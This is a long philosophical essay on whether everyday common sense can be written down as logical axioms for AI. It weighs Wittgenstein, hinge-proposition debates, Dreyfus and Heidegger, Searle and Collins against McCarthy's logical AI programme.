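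Wittgenstein also thought that an explanation can succeed without explaining every word in it. In section 87 he explained the name "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. Someone could ask who the Israelites were, or what he meant by "Egypt", and keep questioning each answer down to words like "red". He replied that an explanation needs a further one only to prevent a misunderstanding. By this standard, a programmer does not have to give the critic a rule for every word in every rule.

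### Where the machine stops reading

The usual reply to the regress is that in a computer it ends in a mechanism. A logical program stores sentences, but it also has a procedure for deriving new ones. The procedure looks for a stored sentence of the form "if P then Q", compares P with the other sentences symbol by symbol, and adds Q to the store if it finds a match. The circuits make the comparison because engineers built them to, without consulting a description of how to compare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar view of the mind in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), where following instructions ends in elementary operations that the nervous system performs without further instructions.

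Carroll's and Ryle's regresses therefore fail as objections to logical AI. They would defeat a machine that consisted only of sentences, but McCarthy's designs always included a program to draw the conclusions. The regresses show that every reasoner needs something besides the statements it consults, but they don't show that this extra part can't be put into words. Engineers can describe the circuit completely, even though their description can't do the circuit's work.

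The reply is less complete for the leaf example. A machine can get from "b is a leaf" to "b is part of a plant" by comparing symbols, but it cannot establish in this way that the thing in front of a camera is a leaf. A person or a separate recognition program has to supply that sentence. If programmers train the recognition program on photographs, as they now usually do, part of the system's information about leaves lies outside its axioms. This gives real but limited support to the doubt about whether common sense can be stated in logic. McCarthy's theory of skiing has a similar gap, because it leaves out how the skier moves the joints.

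Wittgensteinians object to the idea that rules for applying rules can end in a mechanism. A mechanism fixes what happens, they argue, but following a rule requires a difference between what happens and what is correct. This argument builds on section 193, where Wittgenstein observed that people talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt.

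Kripke developed the point in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers below some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. If N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, no calculator's answers will ever show whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. We cannot settle the question by asking what the calculator would do if it never malfunctioned, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and a device that is malfunctioning as a multiplier may be working perfectly as something else. Its physical properties do not settle which program it is supposed to run. The designers' intentions settle this for an ordinary calculator, but an object that fell from the sky would have no designers, and neither does the brain.

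The rejoinder is convincing about mechanisms, but it barely weakens McCarthy's project. His machines would have designers and users who could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and he needed no other source of correctness. The rejoinder also applies equally to brains, so it cannot by itself show that people have something machines lack. A critic who says that people get their standards from a shared practice has changed the question from what a machine can do to whether the machine is following rules or its users are following rules with its help.

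Even so, a practical difficulty remains. The cannery's axiom about hot bacteria fails in hot springs. This makes it somewhat like quus, except that the divergence is real. The axiom doesn't include the limits of its own reliability. At level four, where any program may use any fact, whoever reuses it therefore has to judge whether it still applies, or write that judgement down as well.

### Turing and the wrong product

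Alan Turing's paper *On Computable Numbers* (1936) analysed how a human clerk calculates by fixed rules, and broke the work into steps so simple that a machine could perform them. According to Floyd (2016), in *Chains of Life*, Turing had sent Wittgenstein a copy by February 1937, and the two men discussed it that summer. Floyd argues that they influenced each other considerably. Wittgenstein later remarked that Turing's machines are really humans who calculate, which draws attention back to the clerk's understanding.

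In 1939 Turing attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, where they disagreed about contradictions. Turing worried that engineers might rely on a calculus with a hidden contradiction and build a bridge that fell down. He pointed out that someone who learned to multiply in Frege's logical system could reach a wrong product through the contradiction Russell had found in it. Wittgenstein answered that people would not call this multiplying.

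Wittgenstein's answer works for people, who already know how to multiply and would notice a mistake. It does not protect a machine that has only the formal rules. The machine would derive the wrong product as readily as the right one, and someone outside it would have to object. Turing was therefore right about the danger, though this also supports Wittgenstein's view that the formal rules alone do not determine what counts as multiplication.

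### Shanker's criticism and McCarthy's answer

The philosopher Stuart Shanker used Wittgenstein's side of this argument against AI. In *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the Nature of Church's Thesis* (1987), he argued that a machine's causal steps are not calculation, because calculating means following norms. He attacked the field more broadly in "AI at the Crossroads", a chapter in *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Brian Bloomfield. McCarthy reviewed the collection under the same title.

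According to McCarthy's hostile account, Shanker considered the idea of artificial intelligence a "category error", a mistake like asking what colour Tuesday is. McCarthy found this almost unintelligible. He could not tell whether Shanker thought there was any activity in which programs must always perform worse than people, and suspected that Shanker did not. Much of the chapter seemed to him an extreme demand that explanations never connect different levels of organisation. For instance, Shanker had written that psychologists may not use neural nets to explain the results of reaction-time studies. McCarthy also complained that none of the chapter's 124 notes cited the technical literature of the previous thirty years. Shanker had accused AI researchers of equating what a program knows with Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information. McCarthy knew of no significant pioneer who had done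 so, and he found that the Shannon paper Shanker cited, on chess programs, never mentioned the measure.

These complaints about scholarship are fair, but they do not affect the argument about norms. If Shanker was not predicting performance, then good performance could not refute him, and his argument did not threaten a project that aimed at performance.

McCarthy thought that philosophers and sociologists had no right to claim they had shown common sense to be unformalisable. He called Wittgenstein the "pioneer sinner in this respect". He wrote that anyone who wants to show that something is impossible has to prove theorems, as Boltzmann, Gödel and Turing did. This standard is too strict, because a theorem about common sense would need a mathematical definition of common sense, and whether there can be one is part of the dispute. Even Turing's result depended on an informal argument that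 his machines capture what a clerk does when calculating, and without that argument his theorem would have been only about the machines.

More reasonably, he also asked critics to describe the easiest task they thought computers, or at least current methods, could not do. The rule-following argument does not supply one, but the pupil's task of continuing past the given examples suggests a kind of test. Researchers now give language models tests of this kind.

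The sociologist Harry Collins gave an example in the same collection. A cricket team accidentally had an extra man on the field during an over, and nobody noticed until much later. The rule book did not cover the case, so the referee had to decide what to do. McCarthy thought that the referee probably weighed fairness, how the players and spectators would see the decision, the authority of the officials and the need to keep the game going. He agreed with Collins that extending the rule book would not solve the problem, since it might take an impossible number of rules. He hoped instead to formalise contexts and to add nonmonotonic rules for extending them to new circumstances. This work was only beginning, and he admitted that the approaches "still may not work".

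## Are our most basic certainties statements that could be written down?

Suppose Anna walks into a kitchen and sits on a chair without checking that there is a floor under it. In one sense she is certain the floor is there, since she trusts her whole weight to it. It is less clear that her certainty is a statement, which somebody could write down as "There is a floor under the chair" and add to a machine's store of sentences. Wittgenstein wrote about certainties of this kind in the last eighteen months of his life, and his readers still disagree about whether he took them to be statements.

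### Moore's truisms

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had already tried to write some of these certainties down. *A Defence of Common Sense* (Moore, 1925) lists truisms that he claimed to know for certain. There is a living human body that is his. It was born at a certain time, was smaller then, and has never been far from the surface of the earth. The earth existed for many years before his body was born. He has had dreams, feelings and expectations, and as he writes, the mantelpiece is nearer to his body than the bookcase. He added a general truism, that very many other people have often known the corresponding things about themselves.

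Moore was answering philosophers whose views conflicted with these truisms. In *What we all know*, Vanrie reads Moore as reminding these philosophers that they share a settled understanding of words with everyone else and cannot abandon it.

Moore's list looks encouraging for logical AI, because its sentences are plain and most of them could be written in first-order logic without much trouble. But the list is short, and it mentions a mantelpiece, a bookcase and a pen but not the floor.

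### Neither known nor doubted

Wittgenstein discussed Moore's papers with the American philosopher Norman Malcolm in 1949, and wrote notes on the subject until two days before his death in April 1951. His editors published a selection in 1969 as *On Certainty*. In it, Wittgenstein agreed that nobody can seriously doubt Moore's truisms, but denied that Moore knew them. "I know" often means that one has proper grounds (§18), and here there are none to give. In normal circumstances, my having two hands is as certain as anything I could offer as evidence for it (§250). Anna could look down at the floor, but she has no more reason to trust what she sees than to trust the floor.

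Wittgenstein said that such things "stand fast", rather than that they are known. People do not learn them explicitly but can discover them later, like the axis around which a body turns. The movement around the axis keeps it still, and nothing outside holds it in place (§152). Together these certainties form an inherited background against which people tell true from false (§94). He also compared them to hinges on which questions and doubts turn (§§341–343). He added that lack of time to investigate everything is not the only reason people leave them alone: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Anna can wonder whether the chair is clean, or whether someone else was using it, because she is not also wondering about the floor.

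Other remarks in the notes are about behaviour. Wittgenstein wrote that giving grounds ends in "an ungrounded way of acting" (§110), not in propositions that strike us as true (§204). He wanted to think of our basic certainty as "something animal", beyond being justified or unjustified (§359). He wrote that children learn to sit in armchairs without learning that armchairs exist (§476).

These remarks are hard to reconcile with section 341, where the hinges are propositions exempt from doubt.

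### Ways of acting or propositions?

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *The Animal in Epistemology*, takes the remarks about acting as Wittgenstein's considered view. A proposition must be able to be true or false. Wittgenstein wrote that the ground of what is true is neither true nor false (§205), so she concludes that a hinge is a way of acting, not a proposition. It looks like a proposition only once a philosopher puts it into words. On this view, Anna's certainty about the floor consists in her sitting down as she does. Moyal-Sharrock also argues that this stops a regress. If the most basic certainties were beliefs in propositions, one could always ask what justified them, and then what justified that, but the question doesn't apply to a way of acting.

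On this account, the sentence "There is a floor under the chair" can either give information or express a rule. A builder showing a visitor round a half-finished house might say it to give useful information. In Anna's kitchen the same words would puzzle everyone, because they could only express a rule that nobody there needs to hear. Moyal-Sharrock (2003), in *Logic in Action*, describes someone who hands a token to a cloakroom attendant and announces "This is a token", when the attendant needs only the number on it. She allows that people can sensibly state a hinge when teaching it, for example to a child or a foreign speaker.

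The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks that hinges are propositions. Moyal-Sharrock quotes and answers one of his objections. If Napoleon won the battle of Austerlitz in 1805, it follows that the universe is more than five minutes old. Pritchard argues that someone who sees this can hardly avoid taking some favourable attitude to the conclusion, so the conclusion must be a proposition. He suggests that this attitude is not ordinary belief, which lets him deny that the person knows the conclusion. Moyal-Sharrock replies that nobody makes this inference, because nobody could believe anything about Austerlitz without already being certain that there was a past.

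Her reply plausibly explains how people become certain, but it does not show that the entailment is missing, because whether one sentence follows from another does not depend on which a person accepted first. A machine could derive "The universe is more than five minutes old" from a date in a history book, even if the derivation gave nobody a reason to believe it. Pritchard's reading therefore fits a logical store more naturally, though that is not evidence that Wittgenstein held it.

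Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), wrote half of their joint book each. They agree that people do not know their hinges, do not reach them by reasoning, and could not raise a doubt without them. They disagree about three things:

- **Whether hinges have propositional content.** Moyal-Sharrock holds that hinges work as rules and so cannot be propositions. Pritchard holds that a hinge can be rooted in action and work like a rule, while there is still a particular proposition to which the person is committed.
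- **Whether hinges are foundations.** She thinks that Wittgenstein kept the idea that knowledge has foundations, but made them out of ways of acting. Pritchard calls the resulting view "profoundly anti-foundationalist", because the chain of reasons ends in commitments that have no rational standing of their own.
- **What is wrong with "There are physical objects".** Wittgenstein called this sentence nonsense (§35). Moyal-Sharrock takes him to mean that it expresses a rule which makes other sentences meaningful, and she reports that Pritchard considers it plain nonsense.

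Only the disagreement about content matters much for logical AI. It is narrow, because both philosophers can write down the sentence about the floor. They differ on whether that sentence states the content of Anna's certainty or merely describes how she behaves.

### Rules for weighing evidence

In *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Crispin Wright (2004) treats hinges as propositions that express or reflect rules for weighing evidence. Suppose someone counts thirteen satsumas and seven bananas in a bowl that appears to hold nothing else, then counts twenty-one pieces of fruit in all. At least one thing must be wrong: one of the three counts, the claim that the bowl holds nothing else, or the sum 13 + 7 = 20. People never blame the sum, but always blame a count or suspect that somebody slipped in another piece of fruit.

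Wright distinguishes three kinds of hinge. People protect the first kind, such as simple sums and normally "I have two hands", from evidence that seems to go against it. The second kind includes "My name is Crispin Wright", which has so much evidence behind it that if Wright doubted his name, he could hardly trust evidence at all. The third kind includes "The earth has existed for many years". Arguably nothing counts as evidence for or against this statement, but without it no document or ruin would be evidence about the past.

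Anna's certainty about the floor under her chair fits none of these kinds, because it concerns a single occasion. It is closer to what Wright calls the presuppositions of a particular enquiry, such as that one's eyes are working now. He compares relying on them to the risk a cyclist takes in trusting the steering and the road surface. He suggests that a person may rely on such a presupposition if there is no evidence against it and trying to justify it would start an endless series of further checks. If Anna tested the floor with her foot, for example, she would be relying on the part of the floor she was standing on.

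Wright's account also raises a difficulty for Moyal-Sharrock's step from "rule" to "not a proposition". People use rules of evidence to find out what is true, so a rule can be bad if the world is not as it presupposes. In her own example, "No one was ever on the moon" was a hinge for Wittgenstein's contemporaries, and people gave it up after the 1969 landing. She describes this as dropping an obsolete rule, not as finding that a statement was false. But people dropped it because astronauts had walked on the moon, and it is hard to see what else falsifying it would have involved.

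Logical AI can accommodate much of Wright's view. We rely on the floor until we have a specific reason not to, which is a default like the assumption that a bird cage needs a top. To handle the fruit bowl example, builders also have to add a ranking of the stored sentences, because logic does not determine which to give up when they contradict one another. Wright notes that the human ranking is complex, since it has to weigh the senses against memory, theory and the word of other people, but he gives no reason to think that nobody could write it down.

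### Countless and unnoticed

Alejandro Tomasini Bassols, in *Wittgenstein and the Myth of Hinge Propositions*, thinks this whole discussion has mistaken a figure of speech for a theory. Wittgenstein used the hinge metaphor only three times in *On Certainty*. He also compared philosophers to flies in a bottle, and nobody treats "fly" as a technical term. This is a fair objection to treating "hinge" as a technical term, but a weaker one to the idea behind it, which Wittgenstein also expressed through the images of an axis, a river bed and scaffolding.

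Tomasini Bassols himself accepts the idea. He compares each assertion to the tip of a "propositional iceberg". When a host asks a guest to take a chair, both assume that the chair is a physical object, though neither would think to mention it. If asked, both would correctly say that it is. There are indefinitely many of these background propositions, and people discover them only slowly and with effort, which should worry anyone building a knowledge base.

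If this is correct, Anna's certainties are the kind of thing that can be stored as statements in logic, but someone has to find them. She relies on the floor being there and bearing her weight, the chair not being a realistic painting, its legs not turning to liquid, and so on, with no natural end.

The sheer number is the smaller problem, because general sentences cover any number of cases, as "every bacterium" did in McCarthy's proof. One might write:

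∀p ∀c ∀t ((sits(p, c, t) ∧ sound(c, t) ∧ supported(c, t)) → heldup(p, t))

In words, anyone who sits at time t on a sound, supported chair is held up. Suppose the machine also assumes by default that chairs are sound and supported. If it is told only that Anna has sat down on a chair, it infers that she is held up. If it is then told that carpenters have removed the floor, and it has stored the fact that a chair with no floor under it is unsupported, it withdraws that conclusion. The condition that the chair be sound also covers the case of the liquid legs, provided that another sentence states that a chair with liquid legs is not sound.

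A more serious problem is that the certainties go unnoticed, since nobody can write down an assumption that has never occurred to them. Wittgenstein said that people can discover afterwards what stands fast for them, and a machine's mistakes would help. If a program predicted that Anna would stay up with the floor gone, its builders would learn that they had forgotten about support. But they would find the gaps one at a time and never know how many were left. The iceberg therefore supports the doubt about scale but not the doubt about statement, because anyone who notices one of these certainties can state it.

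### The missing premise

Suppose instead that Moyal-Sharrock is right and Anna's certainty is a way of acting. The axiom about chairs is then not the same thing as her certainty, and a machine that stores it does not become certain in the way she is. But McCarthy wanted machines that draw the right conclusions, and the axiom can help with that whether people believe it or simply sit down. A critic who wants to show that nobody can usefully formalise such certainties needs a further premise:

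*However fully someone describes a way of acting in sentences, a machine that reasons from those sentences will miss conclusions that a person who acts in that way would draw.*

The passages on acting in *On Certainty* do not establish this premise, and parts of Moyal-Sharrock's account count against it. She grants that people can put hinges into words as rules, and that these rules are logically related to beliefs. For instance, nobody could conclude that a blurred photograph shows a hand without the rule "This is what we call a hand". She has also counted about 300 examples of hinges in *On Certainty*, including "I am now sitting in a chair", and the ones she quotes are short sentences. And if it makes sense to state a hinge to a learner who lacks it, it should make sense to state it to a machine, which starts with none.

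A program can have something like a hinge in her sense. Its builders could leave out the default about floors and write a procedure that never checks the floor unless a report mentions damage. Like the circuit that compares symbols, this procedure would work without using a statement about the floor, but its builders could describe it completely.

Exceptions are the best support for the premise. Anna sits down without thinking, but she would stop if the boards creaked or if she smelled smoke from the room below. Similarly, "I have two hands" is no longer a hinge for a patient who wakes after surgery on a badly damaged hand. A written version has to cover whatever would make a person hesitate, and Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could describe normal circumstances precisely (§27). If no manageable set of sentences covers the exceptions, the premise is true. Whether one does depends on how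 varied the exceptions are and how well general sentences cover them, and the way to find out is to try writing the sentences.

Anna also knows how to lower herself onto a chair and shift her weight when it wobbles. This is the same kind of skill as the skier's, and a theory of sitting might well leave it out. It matters to the premise only if such skills also guide what people conclude. Dreyfus argued that they do, and so did John Searle in his account of what he called the Background.

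## Why did Heidegger and Dreyfus hold that everyday understanding is not a theory?

When Anna's chair wobbles, she shifts her weight without thinking. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that such skills underlie all understanding, including what people can put into words. In *Being and Time* (1927) he argued that people first know things by using them and only later, if at all, by describing them. Hubert Dreyfus turned this view into an objection to AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960 when his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete.

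### The hammer

Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. A person can study one as an object with properties, such as its weight and the material of its head, but a carpenter at work normally just swings it and attends to the boards she is joining. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe this as exercising a skill, which need not involve any representation in the mind.

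The skill makes sense only in a setting. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for fastening boards, the boards will be part of a house, and someone wants to live in it. The setting also includes roles, such as carpenter and customer. Heidegger called this whole setting a world. People become familiar with it by growing up in a society and do not have to learn it as a set of facts.

A logician could start writing this down, beginning with "hammers are for driving nails". Heidegger anticipated this. He granted that one can treat the context formally, as a system of relations, but wrote that the relations "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization", because people already live in them before they think about them. His objection is that the formal version leaves something out. Whether a machine needs what is missing is a separate question. A program that orders supplies for a building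 site needs the facts that hammers are used with nails and that the roof comes after the walls, but it may not need a carpenter's feel for the hammer.

### Husserl's infinite task

Heidegger was reacting against his teacher Edmund Husserl, whom the Dreyfuses call the grandfather of AI. Husserl thought that the mind relates to an object through an abstract meaning, which works like a rule about what to expect from objects of that type. Some of these expectations hold as long as the object counts as that type, while others leave room for features it may or may not have. The Dreyfuses point out that this closely resembles Minsky's frames.

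Husserl treated the background in the same way. He held that even the surroundings a person does not notice amount to a very complex system of beliefs, and that a philosopher could in principle step back and make them all explicit. He did see difficulties, because geometry has axioms for circles and triangles but not for everyday shapes such as "scalloped" or "lens-shaped". He left open whether some other idealisation could capture those shapes.

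Over twenty-five years, Husserl found that an account of how people represent everyday objects had to include more and more of their common sense. At seventy-five he called himself a perpetual beginner and his philosophy an "infinite task". The Dreyfuses thought that Minsky had taken on the same task without knowing it. Minsky had expected common sense to require about 100,000 facts, according to notes on a lecture by Dreyfus (1998), *Why Symbolic AI Failed*. By 1982 Minsky was telling a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever attempted.

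This history supports the doubt about scale, but less strongly than the Dreyfuses believed, because Husserl wanted a complete account of how things appear to a conscious subject, while McCarthy wanted a store of useful facts and accepted that it would never be complete. The history does not support the doubt that everyday understanding can be stated at all, because Husserl's trouble was that he always found more to state.

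### The argument from context

The Dreyfuses did not set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People pick out the facts and rules of an everyday situation only within a context and for some purpose.
2. The context is not a further set of facts or beliefs. It consists of skills, practices and ways of telling things apart, which have no content to state.
3. A program that reasons with symbols needs elements that mean the same in every context.
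4. Therefore no set of such elements, with rules for combining them, captures everyday understanding.

Dreyfus had illustrated the first premise in a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books. To translate "The book is in the pen", a translator needs to know the usual sizes of books and pens, which suggest that the pen is a playpen. But in a James Bond film, the book might well be inside a fountain pen. The situation therefore affects which facts are relevant and what they mean, and almost anything people know could matter to some sentence.

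The argument depends most on the second premise. Without it, Husserl could accept the first premise and reply that the context is just more facts. For example, a knowledge base could include the fact that spies in films hide documents in small objects.

To support the second premise, the Dreyfuses distinguished a universe from a world. A set of connected facts can make up a universe, such as the physical universe. A world, such as business or the theatre, is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices within which people's activities make sense. A physicist can describe a small isolated system and later combine it with others, but nobody can isolate the theatre in this way, because a play about a jealous husband makes sense only to people who already know about marriage. The Dreyfuses concluded that the toy blocks of Winograd's SHRDLU were not a small world, and that no number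 of such domains would add up to everyday life.

McCarthy also thought that narrow domains were a dead end, but he concluded that machines need general facts, while the Dreyfuses concluded that collecting facts is the wrong approach. The failure of the toy domains is consistent with both conclusions, so it does not show which is right.

A children's story illustrates the difference. Eugene Charniak, a researcher at MIT, was trying to write a program that could answer questions about such stories. In one, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is Jack's old one. In Dreyfus's 1998 account, a programmer might add the rule that people do not want two things of the same kind. But this rule fails for dollar bills,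 marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, since somebody may already have too many marbles. It is also unclear which of Minsky's frames should contain the rule, because it is not really about birthdays.

The last problem affects only frames, because a sentence in McCarthy's database does not have to go under a heading. The exceptions are a real burden for McCarthy, but Dreyfus stated each of them in a few words. Dreyfus's example therefore supports the doubt about scale, but it is weak evidence that there is a context nobody can state.

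The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the idea that understanding comes only as a whole. In his 1973 review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* for The New York Review of Books, he suggested that a program might reproduce the intelligence of a simpler animal, or some separable part of human ability. Dreyfus replied that intelligence "is not a piecemeal affair", and that a program that could talk about blocks but had no concept of giving or wanting would not be even partly intelligent. Williams answered that he understood the claim but saw no convincing reasons for it, and that Dreyfus had ignored the question about animals. McCarthy's partial theory of skiing slightly supports Williams's view, since it is useful despite leaving much out.

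### Does a skill without a theory rule out a theory?

The carpenter does not consult a theory, just as the cook makes a sauce without a recipe, but somebody else might still be able to give a theory of what the carpenter does. Williams made this point with the planets, whose movements people describe with differential equations although the planets do not solve any. He reported that Dreyfus saw the difference between following a theory and being describable by one, but saw no reason to expect a theory that describes intelligent behaviour.

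Dreyfus therefore needed the further claim that everyday matters have no theoretical structure to discover. The brothers' example was a child who, after several years of playing with liquids every day, may simply recognise typical cases and respond to each in a typical way. In the 1998 lecture, Dreyfus spoke of children learning "10,000 water prototypes". The Dreyfuses thought that attempts to replace these with rules would fail, because either understanding the rules would take more common sense or the formulas would be too complex to be in a child's mind. They contrasted this with theoretical physics, where researchers also rely on background skills but the laws do not mention those skills.

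McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, answered an earlier version of this passage. He could not see how "typical" differed from the generality that a theory needs. He argued that a child who knows from spilled milk what to expect of spilled juice has learned something general, and that the Dreyfuses had not described how the child recognises the similarity. He added that people can observe very little of what their brains do, so recognition may involve steps they do not notice.

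McCarthy was right that a list of cases would not be enough. But an ability can be general without consisting of general statements, and he did not show that the child's ability consists of them. The Dreyfuses' remark about complexity is also inconclusive, because a machine can store formulas that no child could.

Liquids are a poor example for the Dreyfuses. Water behaves the same way whatever people think of it, so there are regularities to find. Hammers and presents suit their argument better, because what counts as a hammer or a welcome present depends on what people do. A theory of presents would have to describe human practices, and no existing science describes these the way physics describes water.

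Their other evidence was the record of failure in symbolic AI, which they called a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for research that has stopped producing new successes. McCarthy agreed in 1986 that the problem of commonsense knowledge was unsolved, but replied that this did not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem only in the 1950s, and formal nonmonotonic reasoning had arrived only in the late 1970s. He also noted that his 1958 proposal had allowed logical reasoning to control processes other than logical inference.

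This is a good answer to anyone who claims impossibility, but Dreyfus insisted that he had never offered a proof of it. Williams apologised for overlooking this disclaimer but doubted that the book kept to it. The philosopher John Haugeland, who defended Dreyfus in the same exchange, said his position was so far "negative and conjectural". McCarthy's complaint that nobody had made a careful case was only partly fair, because Dreyfus had given a sustained argument, although its central premise was a conjecture.

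Dreyfus's account of expertise shows the risk of inferring what machines can do from how people do things. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, a better one listens for the engine straining, and an expert just drives. A chess grandmaster likewise sees the right move without working it out. Dreyfus inferred that a program built from an expert's stated rules will perform like a beginner. Yet the year before his lecture, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without a grandmaster's way of seeing the board, largely by searching through huge numbers of positions. Dreyfus could reply, using a distinction he had made in 1974, that board games are a special case because only the position of the pieces matters, and never, for example, their temperature.

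### Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Searle's Background

Two other philosophers gave related accounts of what lies behind explicit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a former chemist, was mainly interested in science. In *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, Masís cites Polanyi's view that tacit knowing, which people rely on without stating it, produces explicit knowledge, gives it meaning and controls its use. Polanyi extended the argument from workshops to laboratories, where one might have expected theory to be enough on its own. McCarthy had similarly written that the formula for falling bodies is useless without the common sense around it.

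They disagreed about whether anyone could state that surrounding knowledge. Polanyi held that trying to control thought completely by explicit rules is self-contradictory. His claim rules out a system that relies only on stated rules, which McCarthy never proposed, but it doesn't rule out one that states most of what people usually leave tacit.

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, argued that even a plainly worded sentence has definite truth conditions only against what he called the "Background". This is a set of mental capacities that do not represent anything themselves but make all representing possible. One of his examples is the verb "cut". People understand different actions by "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", and they know not to run a lawnmower over a cake, although neither sentence says how to do the cutting.

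If Searle was right, logical AI has a problem with the sentences it stores as well as those it lacks. The builders could add a sentence about how people cut cakes, but Searle would say this sentence needs a Background too. This is the regress of rules again, and in a machine it can end in a procedure. But Searle's examples still give builders reason to expect that even simple verbs will need many extra axioms.

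Searle and Dreyfus held joint seminars on the subject but later fell out. According to Masís, the dispute began when Dreyfus linked Searle's philosophy to Husserl's. Searle approached the Background through logical analysis and located it in the mind, whereas Dreyfus started by describing people absorbed in what they are doing. This difference hardly matters for logical AI, since both denied that the Background consists of beliefs.

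### Papert's equations

Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon, described Dreyfus's central objection in a 1983 history of AI as the claim that nobody can analyse the context of human action into discrete elements. He called the objection "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned" and acknowledged that the published replies had not engaged with it. He was describing researchers' lack of interest in it, which he seems to have regretted.

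One early reply did address context. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who ran a laboratory at MIT with Minsky, wrote a scathing memo about Dreyfus's first papers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes the claim that computers face a circle when the meaning of a word depends on its context. Each word contributes to the context, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

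- x + y = 101
- x − y = 99

By the same reasoning, nobody could solve these equations, because finding x requires knowing y and finding y requires knowing x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert accused Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy", declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out.

He was right about the circle, but the equations are an easy case because they come with a complete list of the unknowns and the relations between them. Dreyfus's later example of the book in the pen is harder, since no one can say in advance which facts will be relevant. Papert admitted that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and argued only that Dreyfus had not explained why.

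Papert also discussed the use of the word "game", which Dreyfus had cited as an example of behaviour that nobody can formalise. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers who could not see its program would find approximate descriptions of how it sorts, but perhaps never the exact criterion. They might even conclude that no program could do what the computer does. So a failure to find rules for "game" does not show that a computer cannot use the word as people do.

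This argument defends AI in general better than it defends McCarthy. Papert pointed out that the instructions in such a program look nothing like "if six edges are seen". A machine could therefore sort cubes or recognise games without containing any sentence about edges or players, which would put it at level one in McCarthy's terms.

### Ambiguity tolerance

Dreyfus's phrase "ambiguity tolerance" comes from the same early work. He wrote that a chess player makes the idea of danger as precise as the decision requires, without having to remove every possible ambiguity. He thought digital computers lack this ability by definition.

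McCarthy's answer relied on default assumptions. McCarthy (1981), in *Ambiguity Tolerance and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, gives the example of a law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts might apply it for years before a defendant says that he did not know the man was an official, or that he wrongly thought he was. The law did not specify whether the official's actual position matters or only what the defendant believed:

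| Case | Is the man an official? | Does the defendant think so? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bribery | yes | yes |
| "I didn't know he was an official" | yes | no |
| "I thought he was, but he wasn't" | no | yes |

In ordinary cases the two answers agree, so a program can use the single concept "attempting to bribe an official" and assume by default that both conditions hold. If only one holds for some defendant, the assumption leads to a contradiction, and the program can then replace the concept with two narrower ones while still using the old one in ordinary cases. McCarthy wanted this to work even if the programmer had never thought of the ambiguity.

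He added a third defence that is harder to fit into the table. A man lets it be known that he will pay $5,000 to any official who can fix his drunk-driving conviction, but no official can. The man argues that there was nobody he was attempting to bribe. This defence depends on whether an attempt needs a particular target, so the program would have to split the concept in another way.

This is McCarthy's best reply to Dreyfus, because it describes a mechanism for part of an ability that Dreyfus said computers could not have. However, he was proposing an extension of his methods, and the 1981 abstract does not report a working program. The mechanism also depends on the program's stored facts. The program will find the second defence only if it has facts about mistaken beliefs and can connect them with bribery. Finding the ambiguity does not determine how to rule on it, though McCarthy did not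 claim that it would, and lawyers would disagree about the ruling too.

### A body or a society?

In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of a later edition of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a response. McCarthy wrote one review, and Harry Collins, the sociologist with the cricket example, wrote another. In *Embedded or embodied*, Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's predictions but thought he had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. He argued that Dreyfus had exempted science and mathematics from the criticism he applied to everyday culture, which made formal knowledge look more separate from social life than it is, and had overlooked how much computers achieve with their users' help.

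Dreyfus and Collins disagreed mainly about the role of the body. Dreyfus held that people who have learned to talk like surgeons do not understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, replied that someone can learn to discuss surgery fluently, including the purpose of the cuts, without being able to distinguish them by sight. He called this interactional expertise and offered himself as an example. He believed he could talk fluently and creatively about how gravitational waves affect detectors, although he could not do much of the physicists' routine work. For Collins, understanding depends on taking part in a society and its language. He predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, unless someone found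 a way to embed it in social life. He thought the machine would need only a minimal body.

Collins's own fluency is limited evidence, because he had a human body and a lifetime of ordinary physical experience before he met any physicists. Still, it suggests that people can acquire much practical understanding through talk, which counts against the idea that such understanding is entirely bodily. This weakens the doubt about whether it can be stated, but Collins was not an ally of logical AI. He agreed with Dreyfus that intelligence requires tacit knowledge that nobody can acquire by formal means, and a person who learns from years of conversation does not first turn it into axioms.

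## How did McCarthy propose to put common sense into logic?

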